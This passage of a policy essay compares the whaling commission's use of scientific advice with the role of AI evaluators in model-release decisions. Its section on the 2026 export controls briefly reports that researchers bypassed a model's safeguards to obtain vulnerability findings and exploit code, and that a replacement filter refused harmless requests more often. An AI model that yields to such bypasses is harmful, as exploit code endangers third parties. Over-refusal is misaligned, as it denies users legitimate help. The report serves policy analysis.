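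The rule relies on the idea that a whale population can replace the most whales each year at some middle size. The maximum sustainable yield is the catch the population can support at that size. The classes, which are still in the Schedule, depend on how far a stock is from that size.

| Class | Size of the stock | Largest catch allowed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Initial management stock | More than 20% above the most productive size | 90% of the maximum sustainable yield |
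| Sustained management stock | From 10% below the most productive size to 20% above it | 90% of the maximum sustainable yield, reduced by a tenth for every 1% that the stock is below the most productive size |
| Protection stock | More than 10% below the most productive size | None |

The Commission also decided what should happen when the scientists were unsure. Whalers could not begin hunting an initial management stock until the Committee had a satisfactory estimate of its size. They could then take no more than 5% of the estimated original stock in a year, unless there was evidence that a higher catch would be safe. But a stock that had stayed stable for a long time under roughly constant catches went into the middle class unless there was positive evidence against it. So the rules put the burden of proof on people who wanted to hunt in some cases and on people who wanted to stop them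 in others. The Commission made these choices about acceptable risk in advance and left the scientists to estimate the numbers, which is roughly the division of labour the second view recommends.

Small differences in the estimates of stock size led to large differences in the catch limit. Suppose a stock is most productive at 60,000 whales and can then replace 2,400 a year. If there are 60,000 whales, the limit is 90% of 2,400, or 2,160. If there are 57,000, which is 5% fewer, the limit falls by half to 1,080. At 54,000 it reaches zero, so a 10% difference between two scientists' estimates could decide whether any hunting was allowed.

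They also had to estimate the number of whales before whaling, because they generally assumed that baleen whales, the group that includes blue, fin and sei whales, were most productive at 60% of that number. In the example, the original stock would have been 100,000. If it had really been 115,000, the most productive size would be 69,000, and the present 60,000 whales would be 13% below it. The stock would move from a full quota to complete protection, even though the estimate of living whales had not changed.

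The scientists needed to know a stock's present size, its original size, its most productive size and its yield at that size, and they could observe none of these directly. They relied on past catches, the ages of dead whales and how many whales boats caught per day. All of this evidence was open to dispute. Boats with better engines can keep up their daily catch while the whales decline. If a fleet hid some of its past catch, as the Soviet fleets did, scientists could underestimate how many whales there had once been. To find the most productive size from observation alone, scientists would have had to follow a population at several sizes for decades.

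Andresen accepts that the data were often poor, that the Committee still disagreed and that the Commission did not always follow it. But he sees the rule as a sign that the Commission wanted to give science a much larger part in its decisions. By 1976 every whale stock had its own quota.

AISI's staff have wanted a similar rule for AI. In *Early lessons* they described capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that "should trigger certain actions", and hoped to define in advance which test results would count as crossing one. If a government or a developer adopted such a rule, evaluators would come close to deciding whether a model could be released, without any formal power to do so. A developer whose model was near a threshold would have a strong reason to dispute the test. It would often have plausible grounds, because AISI's staff say it is an open scientific question how fully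 tests can reveal what a model can do.

### The moratorium debate

The campaign for a complete halt to commercial whaling began before the New Management Procedure. In 1972 the UN Conference on the Human Environment in Stockholm called for a ten-year moratorium and much more research. *Evolution of the IWC Scientific Committee* (Goodman, 2017) reports that the Scientific Committee agreed by consensus that science could not justify a blanket moratorium. Goodman works at a Japanese research institute and has belonged to Japan's delegation since 1998, but earlier attended the Commission's meetings for Canada, starting in 1979.

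The procedure the Commission adopted two years later suited this answer, because it stopped the hunting of depleted stocks and let whalers keep hunting the others. Campaigners and some governments wanted to stop the hunting of every stock. Between 1972 and 1982 the Commission received 29 proposals for a moratorium, by Goodman's count, and rejected 28. The one that passed, in 1982, set commercial catch limits at zero from 1986 and committed the Commission to a full assessment of the stocks by 1990. The vote was 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions. Goodman notes that the Committee had not advised that conservation required it.

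By then the scientists no longer agreed. Those from non-whaling countries generally supported a moratorium, arguing that whaling should stop if nobody knew how many whales there were. Scientists from the main whaling countries saw no scientific reason to close every hunt regardless of the state of each stock.

The FAO, the UN's food agency, sided with the second group. In 1964 it had threatened to stop helping the Commission because it allowed too much whaling, but in a 1982 statement, which Andresen quotes, the FAO found "no scientific justification for a global moratorium". It added that people could defend a moratorium on moral or aesthetic grounds, but that these seemed to be outside the Commission's remit. The FAO also thought that carefully monitored hunting was the best and perhaps the only way to find out how many whales a stock could replace.

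Holt, who had once worked for the FAO, now disagreed with it. He argued that a moratorium would let the Commission get down to "real science", because researchers could study the social relations of whales only if nobody was hunting them.

To some extent, Holt and the FAO were asking different questions. Scientists can learn from hunting how a population responds to catches, though at some risk to the population, but they learn much less about how undisturbed whales live together. Neither argument establishes that a particular stock would have declined without a moratorium. Opponents of the moratorium also wanted the FAO's statement to prove more than it does, since even if science does not require a halt, that does not mean science forbids one. Whether to stop hunting until the numbers are better depends on whether people would rather risk losing whales or a catch, and biologists have no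 special authority on that.

Both sides had a legal reason to argue about science anyway. The convention required amendments to be "based on scientific findings", so a government that thought whaling was wrong had to offer a scientific argument for ending it, rather than just saying so and asking for a vote. Governments that wanted to continue had to answer in the same terms. This is good evidence for the second view's claim about risk, because the Committee's members were arguing over a question their data could not settle, and each side could accuse the other of bad science.

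Andresen concludes that the motives for the moratorium were mainly political and that science was not a driving force. He admits that as a Norwegian he may be biased, since Norway strongly opposed the measure. But he points out that Switzerland, which had no whaling interests, did not think the scientific findings fully justified zero quotas either. The New Management Procedure already protected the most threatened stocks, so the moratorium mainly added protection for stocks that the procedure would have let whalers hunt.

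### Why the Committee split

People who hold the second view would blame the New Management Procedure for the Committee's split. The procedure made a scientific classification almost equivalent to a quota, so governments that cared about the quota had to fight over the classification. It is also plausible that the data were too poor for honest scientists to agree, or that the Committee divided because new governments joined the Commission with the fixed aim of ending whaling.

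The timing does not fit the first explanation very well. Slijper, the Dutch scientist, dissented throughout the 1950s, when no rule tied the Committee's findings to a quota, though a lower quota would still have hurt the Dutch fleet. Andresen finds that relations within the Committee, and between the Committee and the Commission, improved from the mid-1960s to the late 1970s, and the New Management Procedure was in force for the last few of those years. He dates the extreme polarisation to the 1980s, and it continued after 1986, when the Committee's estimates no longer set any commercial quotas. The estimates still mattered because they could have helped to reopen the hunt, but the rule alone does not explain when the trouble began.

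Poor data alone cannot explain the split either. The data were also poor in 1972, when the Committee reached a consensus against a blanket moratorium. Poor data made disagreement possible, but they give no obvious reason for scientists from whaling countries to be on one side and those from non-whaling countries on the other. Something else seems to have determined who took which side.

The growth in membership fits the dates better. The Commission had about 15 members for most of its first thirty years, then 23 in 1979, 32 in 1981 and 41 in 1983. The first newcomers were whaling countries, which the United States had pressed to join so that the rules would cover their fleets. Most of the later ones had no whaling tradition, and Andresen has little doubt that environmental groups lobbied them to join to reach a three-fourths majority. The moratorium probably would have failed without their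 votes. If 7 of the 23 members in 1979 had opposed it, the other 16 would have made up only 70% of the vote.

This explains the vote in the Commission but not the division in the Committee. Goodman blames the new members for both. He notes that 29 scientists from eleven countries attended the Committee in 1976 and 202 from thirty countries attended in 2004, but these meetings are too far apart to show what happened before 1982. Andresen describes a group of five or six scientists, informally led by Holt, who did much of the arguing against whaling. Holt came to represent the Seychelles, one of the new members, but the others were from the United States, the Netherlands and Australia, which had all been members in the 1960s. Most of the new governments were passive. They often missed meetings, and by the end of the 1980s thirteen had failed to pay their fees. They supplied many votes in the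 Commission but apparently few of the leading scientists in the Committee.

The most likely explanation is that long-standing members came to want opposite things from the Commission, and each could send as many scientists to the Committee as it liked. Because the data were weak, these scientists could defend their governments' positions without saying anything plainly false. The New Management Procedure made winning the argument more valuable, but probably did not start it.

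This could be tested further. If the rule caused the disagreement, the scientists should have disagreed most about stocks near the boundary of a class, where a small change in the estimate altered the quota, and less about equally uncertain stocks far from a boundary. Neither Andresen nor Goodman makes that comparison.

The Commission had also promised to act on the findings of the Committee of Three, whose data were no better than those of the other scientists. But none of the committee's members represented a government with an Antarctic fleet, and the chairman of the Commission and the vice-chairman of the Scientific Committee had chosen them for their expertise. They agreed on specific advice. Three or four people can agree more easily than thirty, and they did not face a worldwide campaign to end whaling. Still, their experience suggests that who appoints the scientists can matter more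 than whether their advice has consequences.

Advisory status may therefore protect AI evaluators less than the second view assumes. The American centre has no power to block a model, but its leadership has still attracted political interest. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, had to leave in 2026 after four days as the centre's director. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to write the centre's mission into law so that a future administration cannot redirect it. A regulator with power over releases might have come under even more pressure.

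## The case that interests and values decide, from the catch procedure refused in 1993

Pessimists about scientific advice think governments and companies follow it when it suits their interests or values, and otherwise find a reason to refuse it. They doubt that an adviser's formal position makes a large difference, an assumption shared by people who want to give advisers legal force and people who want to keep them out of decisions. If the pessimists are right, advisers with the same formal rights will look powerful or weak depending on whether their findings help the people in charge or get in their way.

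Evidence affects interests and values differently. A government with a whaling fleet may change its view of how many whales to catch if scientists find that the whales are disappearing, but a government that thinks killing whales is wrong has no reason to change its mind if scientists find that they are plentiful.

### Hard problems and convenient doubts

Steinar Andresen, the political scientist whose history of the Commission is cited above, attributes its record mainly to the difficulty of the problem and the interests of the states involved. Scholars of environmental treaties call a problem malign when each party gains by doing what harms them all, and benign when the parties mostly want the same thing and only need to coordinate. Antarctic whaling was malign, because if one fleet spared a whale, another could catch it. On this account, advice had little effect until whales were so scarce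 that the states had less to compete for.

In *Scientific Uncertainty and the Politics of Whaling* (2006), Michael Heazle argues that scientific findings leave room for more than one interpretation, and that governments choose the one that serves them. Whaling nations treated uncertainty about the stocks as a reason not to cut quotas when they dominated the Commission, and opponents of whaling treated it as a reason to stop the hunt when they had the votes.

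Doubt was a better reason to limit whaling than to continue it. Whalers who wrongly spare a healthy stock lose some years' catch, but the whales are still there, whereas a declining stock that they wrongly hunt may need decades to recover. The pattern Heazle describes suggests that governments chose arguments to suit their aims, but an argument chosen for that reason can still be sound.

If scientists find a way to set safe catch limits despite doubt, how governments respond helps show whether doubt was the real obstacle. The Scientific Committee spent more than eight years after the 1982 moratorium working on such a method.

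### How the Revised Management Procedure works

The result was the Revised Management Procedure (RMP), the Committee's rule for calculating how many baleen whales of a given stock whalers may safely catch. According to the International Whaling Commission's *Statement issued at the conclusion of the special Commissioners' meeting* (2002), the Committee recognised from the start that its data were limited and would probably remain so. The Commission wanted stable catch limits, a low risk of seriously depleting any stock, and the largest sustainable catch. According to Huseby and Aldrin's *Updated documentation of a Fortran 77 subroutine implementing the catch limit algorithm* (2006), the Committee tested several candidate procedures on simulated whale populations and in 1991 chose the one Cooke had proposed.

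The calculation for a single stock has five steps:

1. Scientists enter the number of whales caught in each past year and the survey estimates of how many were alive, with the margin of error for each estimate. They don't need the ages of dead whales or the number that boats caught per day, which had caused disputes under earlier methods.
2. A simple model reconstructs the population from the first recorded catch to the present. Each year it subtracts the catch and adds the natural increase, which shrinks towards zero as the population approaches its original size.
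3. The model has three unknowns: how productive the stock is, how large it is compared with its original size, and how far the surveys overstate or understate it. A computer works through combinations of the three and gives more weight to those that fit the surveys better.
4. For each combination, the computer calculates a catch limit.
5. The result is a range of possible limits. The final limit is slightly below the middle of the range, at the point where 41% of the weight lies below it.

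Huseby and Aldrin give the population model in step 2 as:

Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ − Cₜ + 1.4184 × μ × Pₜ × (1 − (Pₜ / P₀)²)

Here Pₜ is the number of whales at the start of year t, Cₜ is that year's catch, P₀ is the original population, and μ is productivity, usually between 0 and 0.05.

The catch limit in step 4 depends on D, the present population divided by the original one. With the usual settings, the formula is:

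- Catch limit = 0, if D is 0.54 or less
- Catch limit = 3 × μ × (D − 0.54) × present population, if D is more than 0.54

Suppose a stock originally had 100,000 whales, μ is 0.04, and scientists know both figures exactly. If 70,000 whales are left, D is 0.70, which is 0.16 above the cut-off. The limit is 3 × 0.04 × 0.16 × 70,000, or 1,344 whales a year. If only 50,000 are left, D is 0.50 and the limit is zero. In the model, the stock would then grow by 2,128 a year, so whalers could take 2,000 a year without reducing it, but the procedure allows no catch until the stock recovers past the cut-off.

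| Whales now | Share of original stock | Natural increase in a year | Catch limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50% | 2,128 | 0 |
| 60,000 | 60% | 2,179 | 432 |
| 70,000 | 70% | 2,025 | 1,344 |
| 80,000 | 80% | 1,634 | 2,496 |

At 70,000 whales the limit is smaller than the natural increase, so the stock grows. At 80,000 it is larger, so the stock shrinks. If whalers take the full limit every year, the population settles at about 75,000.

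The New Management Procedure of the 1970s also stopped the hunt at 54% of a stock's original size if the stock was most productive at 60%, but its quotas rose much faster above that point. In the earlier example of a similar stock, the limit rose from zero at 54,000 whales to 2,160 at 60,000. Under the RMP, it rises from zero to 432 over the same range, so scientists who disagree about whether there are 54,000 or 60,000 whales are arguing over a fifth as many catches.

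In practice nobody knows the true figures, so the procedure lowers the limit to allow for the uncertainty. If at least 41% of the weight falls on combinations in which D is 0.54 or less, the limit is zero, even if the best single estimate of D is higher. Before any survey data are entered, every value of D between 0 and 1 counts as equally likely, so 54% of the weight is at or below 0.54 and the limit is zero. Whalers therefore get a quota only if the surveys provide evidence for one.

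The procedure also gives the surveys much less weight than standard statistics would. It multiplies the variance of each survey estimate by 16, which makes the margin of error four times as wide (Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder 2006, *Variants of the Catch Limit Algorithm*). One unusually high count therefore raises the limit only a little.

### Testing the procedure on imaginary whales

In a simulation trial, programmers create an imaginary whale population whose true size and productivity they know. The procedure gets only error-prone surveys and a record of catches, which it uses to set a catch limit. Simulated whalers then take their catch, and the population grows or shrinks. The trial repeats these steps over 100 simulated years.

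The programmers deliberately make some of the procedure's assumptions false. For instance, the imaginary whales have ages and sexes, which the procedure's model leaves out. In the trials by Aldrin and colleagues, some populations began near their natural size and others at 30% or 5% of it, and the most productive could sustain a catch rate four times that of the least productive. Other trials have included whalers who reported only half their catch, surveys that overestimated the population by half, and disasters that killed many whales in one year. The false catch reports were a realistic test because Soviet fleets had misreported their catches.

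Simulations can test only the errors that somebody thinks of, and 100 years may be too short a run for slow-growing animals. Aldrin and colleagues found that many of the simulated populations were still growing at that point, so they extended their own trials to 300 years.

The trials also can't determine how cautious to be. Scientists adjusted the procedure until a standard imaginary stock, after 100 years of whaling, reached a chosen share of its natural size, typically between 60% and 72%. A higher target leaves more whales in the sea but allows a smaller catch. How to balance the two is a political question, which the Commission settled by fixing the cut-off at 54% and choosing the cautious 72% target. *Catch limits for western North Pacific sei, Bryde's and common minke whales*, by Japan's RMP Team, uses a 60% target for the commercial hunt that Japan began after leaving the convention.

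As under the New Management Procedure, the governments had chosen the acceptable risk, and the scientists had worked out the catches it allowed. The Commission then had to decide whether to adopt the result.

### The refusal at Kyoto

At its May 1993 meeting in Kyoto, the Commission declined to adopt the procedure, although the Scientific Committee had unanimously recommended it. Philip Hammond, the British scientist who chaired the Committee, resigned as chair but remained a member. "The reasons were nothing to do with science, they were political," he told The Independent (*Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*). He had spent more than a third of his working time over the past year on the Committee, and he complained to the Commission's secretary that governments had treated the Committee's advice "with contempt".

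Hammond pointed out that adopting the procedure would not have ended the moratorium. The Commission would still have had to settle whether whalers could kill humanely and how international observers would check their catches. The Independent reported that the anti-whaling governments, led by the United States, Britain and Australia, wanted to extend the moratorium indefinitely, however many whales there were. If so, they still had a reason to refuse the procedure, because once it was adopted they could no longer argue that nobody could calculate a safe catch.

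Britain's position supports this explanation. *The International Whaling Commission*, a later UK Government policy paper, opposes all whaling except limited subsistence hunting by aboriginal communities.

Hammond's critics thought the complaint was naive. In *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a letter to the same newspaper, Taylor asked whether adopting the procedure would not have been just as political as refusing it. Taylor, who belonged to a group of independent environmental scientists, also thought that outsiders could hardly understand the procedure and that nobody outside the Committee had shown that it worked. The procedure considered each species separately, and Taylor feared that it could reduce minke whales, the one species still abundant, to unacceptable levels.

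Taylor was right that either decision would have been political, because no calculation can require a government to allow whaling. But the Commission had chosen the procedure's aims and level of caution, so its members could have objected to them before the scientists finished the work. The worry about minke whales also mixes a prediction with a value judgement. The procedure aimed to keep stocks at roughly 70% of their natural size or more, and whether that is too few depends on what people want whales for. Taylor's demand for outside checking was fairer, because the Committee's members had designed, tested and recommended the procedure themselves.

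The Commission accepted the procedure in 1994 but kept the catch limits at zero. Hammond and Donovan described it as adopted but not yet implemented. Before using it to set quotas, governments wanted a wider scheme with inspectors and observers to make sure whalers kept to their limits. They set up a working group to draft one the same year. According to the International Whaling Commission, they still disagreed eight years later about how many observers to have, how to track ships and who would pay.

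The demand for observers was reasonable, given the Soviet record. It also let governments that wanted no whaling at all prolong the talks without disputing the science, so the Commission's behaviour does not show how many members sincerely wanted an inspection scheme. But solving the scientific problem was not enough to change the catch limits, which supports the idea that uncertainty had been partly a pretext.

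### Refusing in the other direction

The Commission allowed more whaling in the 1960s than its scientists advised, but in 1993 it allowed less than their procedure might have permitted. Johan Ruud resigned as the Committee's chair in 1965 because the Commission ignored warnings about overhunting, and Hammond resigned as chair because the Commission would not adopt a method for allowing some hunting. The Committee had no power to set limits in either case, and the big change between the two was in what most member governments wanted.

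The governments that led the refusal in 1993 had no commercial whaling to protect. This is a problem for the argument that advice needs legal force, which assumes that those who profit from an activity are the ones who refuse advice to restrain it. If the Committee's advice had been binding, these governments would have had to adopt a procedure that might eventually have led to hunting they opposed. A binding AI evaluator could likewise clear a model that an elected government wanted to keep off the market for reasons unrelated to the tests.

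The earlier refusal did more damage than the one in 1993. In the 1960s, fleets killed whales that the stocks needed in order to recover. The 1993 refusal cost would-be whalers some income and hurt the scientists' morale, but it left the whales alive, so a later Commission could still protect them or allow hunting. Norway, which had objected to the moratorium, still allowed its whalers to take 296 minke whales that year, 136 of them for research.

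The Commission has also followed advice on hunting when its members did not oppose the hunt. Commercial whalers had severely depleted the bowhead whales that the Inuit hunted, and the Commission needed to know how many the Inuit could still take without causing the stock to shrink. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) recounts that the scientists gave a cautious lower bound for this number. The Commission accepted their recommendation and set the quota slightly below that bound, so that the stock could recover while the Inuit's needs were met.

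The pessimists can explain why the Commission was willing to discuss this quota, since governments such as Britain's made an exception for aboriginal hunting. But their view doesn't explain the size of the quota, because once the governments had agreed that some hunting was acceptable, the estimate had a large influence on how much they allowed.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted two AI models, and its own evaluators apparently had little influence on the reasons. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, and they used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who used it to defend computer systems.

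On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which restrict what a company may supply to foreigners. Anthropic had to bar every foreign national from both models, including people living in the United States and some of its own employees. It could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

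The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also reported that the abilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge.

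The order came from the Commerce Department, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people with access to the president. They included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seems to have had less influence than some of the others.

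CAISSI, then still called CAISI, is also part of that department. It appears to have tested the model days before the suspension, and its head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. Transformer concludes that CAISSI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. Anthropic had also given the US government and AISI a chance to attack Fable's safeguards before release. No tester had found a method that defeated them across a wide range of tasks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

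CAISSI's role in what followed was clearer. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but refused harmless requests more often. Anthropic reports that CAISSI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and computing power for government tests.

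The tests may have helped officials justify lifting the controls, but the officials also had political reasons to lift them. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles had been pressing the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. When Lutnick announced the approval, he mentioned both the joint analysis of Fable 5 and the need to "strengthen America's leadership in AI".

People disagreed about why the government had imposed the controls. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) reports that the White House was worried about China's access to Mythos 5. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in February Trump had told federal agencies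 to stop using them. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Others thought Anthropic had invited the controls by describing its own model as too dangerous to release widely.

These explanations are compatible, and the public evidence does not show how much each mattered. An official could dislike Anthropic and also fear that China would use its model. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders could not compare the government's reasons with the test results.

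Like the Commission's refusal in 1993, the June order appears to have been stricter than the technical findings required. The comparison depends partly on Anthropic's report of what CAISSI thought, and CAISSI may have told officials something else in private. Even if CAISSI did consider the safeguards strong, that would not mean it had advised that the model was safe to export. The whaling scientists had made a formal, unanimous recommendation, which the Commission clearly refused. There is no public record of any CAISSI recommendation on the export controls, and officials may never have asked for one.

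The report that mattered most came from a company with no official role in advising on the release. It concerned a danger officials already worried about, which fits the idea that they listen to whatever suits them. But the episode also shows that they can respond to a technical finding within days. An evaluator might have had a good deal of influence if it had reported the same weakness first and explained how serious it was compared with what other models could do.

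### Whether the view could be wrong

Someone who infers interests from a decision has not explained the decision, because the inference can never be wrong. If the Commission refuses advice, they can say that its members' values opposed it, and if the Commission accepts, that the advice suited those values. If the White House restricts a model, they can say that security officials prevailed, and if it relents, that the business lobby did.

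To avoid this, one would have to identify the interests from other evidence before looking at the decision. One could then check whether decisions change when the advice changes or only when the interests do.

The RMP is a fairly good test of this kind. Governments had defended the moratorium partly by arguing that scientists could not calculate safe limits. By 1993 the scientists had a method they all supported, but the leading anti-whaling governments still opposed commercial whaling. The catch limits stayed at zero, as the pessimists would predict. The 1982 vote also fits, though less well, because both the advice and the membership had changed by then.

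The bowhead quota is evidence against the strongest version of the view, that scientific findings make no difference. The Antarctic limit of 1965 may be too, since the whaling countries agreed to a large cut that may not have been in their financial interest. They might have been responding to the scientists, but they might also have wanted to save the Commission or avoid blame, so this case is weak evidence either way.

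For AI, a convincing counterexample would be an official or a company that clearly wanted to release a model but delayed it because of an evaluator's finding, when nobody else was pressing for delay. A government that wanted to block a model but approved it after reassuring tests would also count. The lifting of the June controls comes close to the second case, but powerful officials wanted access restored regardless of the tests.

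Even if interests explain most decisions, formal power may still matter. If the whaling convention had required the Commission to use any catch procedure that the Committee recommended unanimously, the governments opposed to whaling would have had to adopt the RMP in 1993 or break the rule. They might never have agreed to such a requirement, and they could have attached conditions to the RMP, as they did in 1994. But the Commission's members write their own rules, while an AI company cannot rewrite a national law that obliges it to act on an evaluator's findings, although it can lobby against one.

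The export controls are an example of formal power making a difference. The Commerce Department already had authority over exports, so the government could force Anthropic to act the same day. Without that authority, officials with the same fears about China or the same grudge against the company would have had to persuade it to act. CAISI belongs to the same department but had no such power, so it could not have stopped the release or prevented the suspension, whatever it had found.

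## Whether being overruled cost the whaling committee its standing

Rejecting the Scientific Committee's advice could harm the committee as well as the whales. Scientists might stop giving it their time, governments might stop funding it, and outsiders might stop believing it. If advisers without power lose credibility as well as influence in this way, that would strengthen the case for making their advice legally binding.

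The Scientific Committee has had plenty of time to lose its standing, because the Commission accepted the Committee's catch procedure in 1994 and has never used it to set a quota. But the Committee could still influence the Commission's other decisions, the courts, and the countries that went on whaling.

### Advice the Commission did not ask for

Talks on an inspection scheme for this procedure, the RMP, had reached an impasse by 2006, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *69th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC69)* (2024). A broader attempt at a settlement failed in 2010, when members could not agree on the moratorium, special permits or catch limits.

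The Commission also restricted what the Committee could advise on. In 1997 it told the Committee not to consider applying the RMP to minke whales in the southern hemisphere unless the Commission asked, and Goodman notes that this instruction still applied twenty years later. These whales were an obvious candidate for a commercial quota, but because of the instruction the Commission never had to refuse a figure for them.

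Meanwhile the Committee took on other work. *Management and conservation at the International Whaling Commission* (Galletti Vernazzani, Burkhardt-Holm and colleagues, 2017) classified 3,259 formal statements in thirteen of the Committee's annual reports from 1986 to 2012. About three-quarters concerned basic research. Statements on hunting rose from 9 in the 1986 report to 14 in the 2012 report, but their share fell from 13% to 4% because the total number of statements grew much faster. Statements on conservation, such as warnings about fishing nets, rose from 3 to 46.

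Goodman sees this as a retreat from the Committee's main duty and thinks the Committee is now too politicised to recommend commercial quotas. Galletti Vernazzani and colleagues, several of whom work for conservation groups, have the opposite complaint. They point out that conservation work received only 9% of the £2.8 million allocated to the Committee in the years they studied, half as much as work on hunting received.

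### Whaling outside the Commission's control

Norway objected to the moratorium, so it does not apply there. Iceland left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with its own objection, and Japan left in 2019. All three have calculated commercial catch limits with versions of the RMP.

Norway, Iceland and Japan accepted the Committee's method but set their own, less cautious targets. Norway lowered the Commission's 72% target in steps to 60%, and Iceland and Japan have also used 60%. For a stock that naturally numbers 100,000, this means aiming to leave 60,000 whales instead of 72,000.

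It is hard to tell how much the method restrains Norwegian whalers. They killed 507 minke whales in 2023, about half their quota of 1,000, so something other than the quota limited the catch. Norway has since raised its quota for 2026, according to the campaign group ORCA's *Norway raises its 2026 whaling quota*.

Japan's quotas are better evidence that the procedure matters. In its last years of special permits, Japan allowed its fleet to kill 134 sei whales a year in the North Pacific. When it began commercial whaling under the RMP in July 2019, it set the sei whale quota at 25. The hunt had also moved from the high seas into Japan's own waters, which may explain part of the drop.

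The Committee now has less chance to check Japan's figures. The Australian Government's *Australia opposes all forms of commercial whaling* records that Japan added fin whales to its commercial hunt in 2024. At the Commission's meeting that September, Britain asked about the state of North Pacific fin whales, which the Committee had last assessed in 1975. The Committee's chair replied that these whales were not on its priority list and that adding them would mean dropping something else, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

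In September 2026, Iceland's government announced a bill to ban whaling permanently, which would leave Norway and Japan as the only countries with commercial hunts, according to All Things Nordic's *Iceland Moves to End Commercial Whaling* (2026). Animal welfare campaigners had protested in Iceland for years (Reuters' *Iceland to Push Whaling Ban, Leaving Norway and Japan Isolated*, 2026).

### Special permits and the 2014 judgment

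Japan began whaling in the Antarctic under special permits soon after the moratorium took effect. The Committee reviewed the research, its members disagreed about it, and Japan kept issuing permits. In 2010 Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states.

The case concerned a programme called JARPA II, which aimed to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. The judges did not try to decide whose biology was better. They asked whether the programme's design and catches were reasonable given the aims that Japan had stated for it, and several pieces of evidence counted against Japan:

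- Japan said it was studying how several whale species competed for food. But it had killed no humpbacks and only 18 fin whales in all, and it had not changed its aims or its minke target to suit.
- Japan had no evidence that, when it set the numbers, it had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing.
- The fleet had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from the programme.
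- Lars Walløe, the Norwegian scientist whom Japan called as its expert, said that Japanese scientists had not always explained clearly how they had calculated the numbers.

In March 2014 the court ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits were not "for purposes of scientific research" and ordered Japan to revoke them. It also held that the convention's members had a duty to cooperate with the Commission and the Committee, and so should give "due regard" to recommendations to assess non-lethal methods. The recommendations were still not binding, but a government that ignored them now risked losing in court.

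The Committee deserves only part of the credit. Its guidelines and past reviews gave the judges a standard for assessing the programme, but much of the scientific argument came from the two sides' expert witnesses. The Committee's criticisms also had no such effect until Australia was willing to sue. But its reviews were public, so the judges could use them, whereas a court could use an AI evaluator's confidential report only if one side could obtain it.

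Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic for one season, then proposed a new programme to kill 333 minke whales a year, 61% fewer than the old target. A specialist panel reviewed the proposal under the 2009 procedure and found that it did not establish a need to kill whales. In October 2015, Japan excluded disputes about marine life from the cases that other countries could bring against it at the International Court of Justice. It started the hunt that December despite the panel's finding.

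The Commission responded to the judgment by giving the Committee's reviews more attention. In 2014 it told the Committee what to examine in future permits, and in 2016 it set up a working group to consider the Committee's reports on them. According to the campaign group Humane Society International, the Commission formally concluded for the first time at its 2018 meeting in Florianópolis that Japan had not shown a need to kill whales for science. At the same meeting, the Commission passed a non-binding declaration against commercial whaling by 40 votes to 27 and rejected a Japanese proposal to allow it again.

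Japan announced in December 2018 that it would leave the commission, and did so in June 2019. It gave up Antarctic whaling and returned to commercial whaling nearer home. The Australian Government's *Japan withdraws from the International Whaling Convention* welcomes the end of the Antarctic hunt but regrets the departure. The court's ruling had reduced the planned catch within a year or so. The end of the Antarctic hunt is hard to count as a success for the Committee, because Japan's departure followed the lost votes of 2018 more closely than anything the scientists had found.

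### The bowhead estimates

The Committee has had much more influence on subsistence hunting by Indigenous communities, although the Commission at first overruled it here too. Until 1977, the Commission exempted Indigenous whalers in northern Alaska from the ban on hunting bowheads. The Committee thought that only about 600 to 2,000 bowheads were left off Alaska and advised against killing any. The Commission ended the exemption in June 1977. In December, after protests from the whalers and the US government, it allowed the whalers to land 12 whales or strike 18 in 1978, whichever came first.

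The whalers said there were many more bowheads than the scientists thought, because some passed under the ice or too far from shore for observers to see. They turned out to be right. Researchers added underwater microphones to the visual counts to detect whales that observers had missed, and estimated about 10,500 bowheads in 2001 and about 17,000 in 2011.

The population was also growing, at an estimated 3.7% a year, but this explains only part of the difference. If there had been 2,000 bowheads in 1977, growth at that rate would have produced fewer than 7,000 by 2011. Assuming steady growth, a population of 17,000 in 2011 implies about 5,000 in 1977. Even the Committee's highest figure was therefore less than half the likely number.

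If the Committee's advice had been binding, the whalers would have lost an important source of food because of a bad estimate. This is a problem for people who want to make scientific advice binding, though a careful law could allow revisions and exceptions. The commissioners allowed the hunt because people depended on it, and there happened to be enough whales. That does not mean they understood the whales better than the scientists did.

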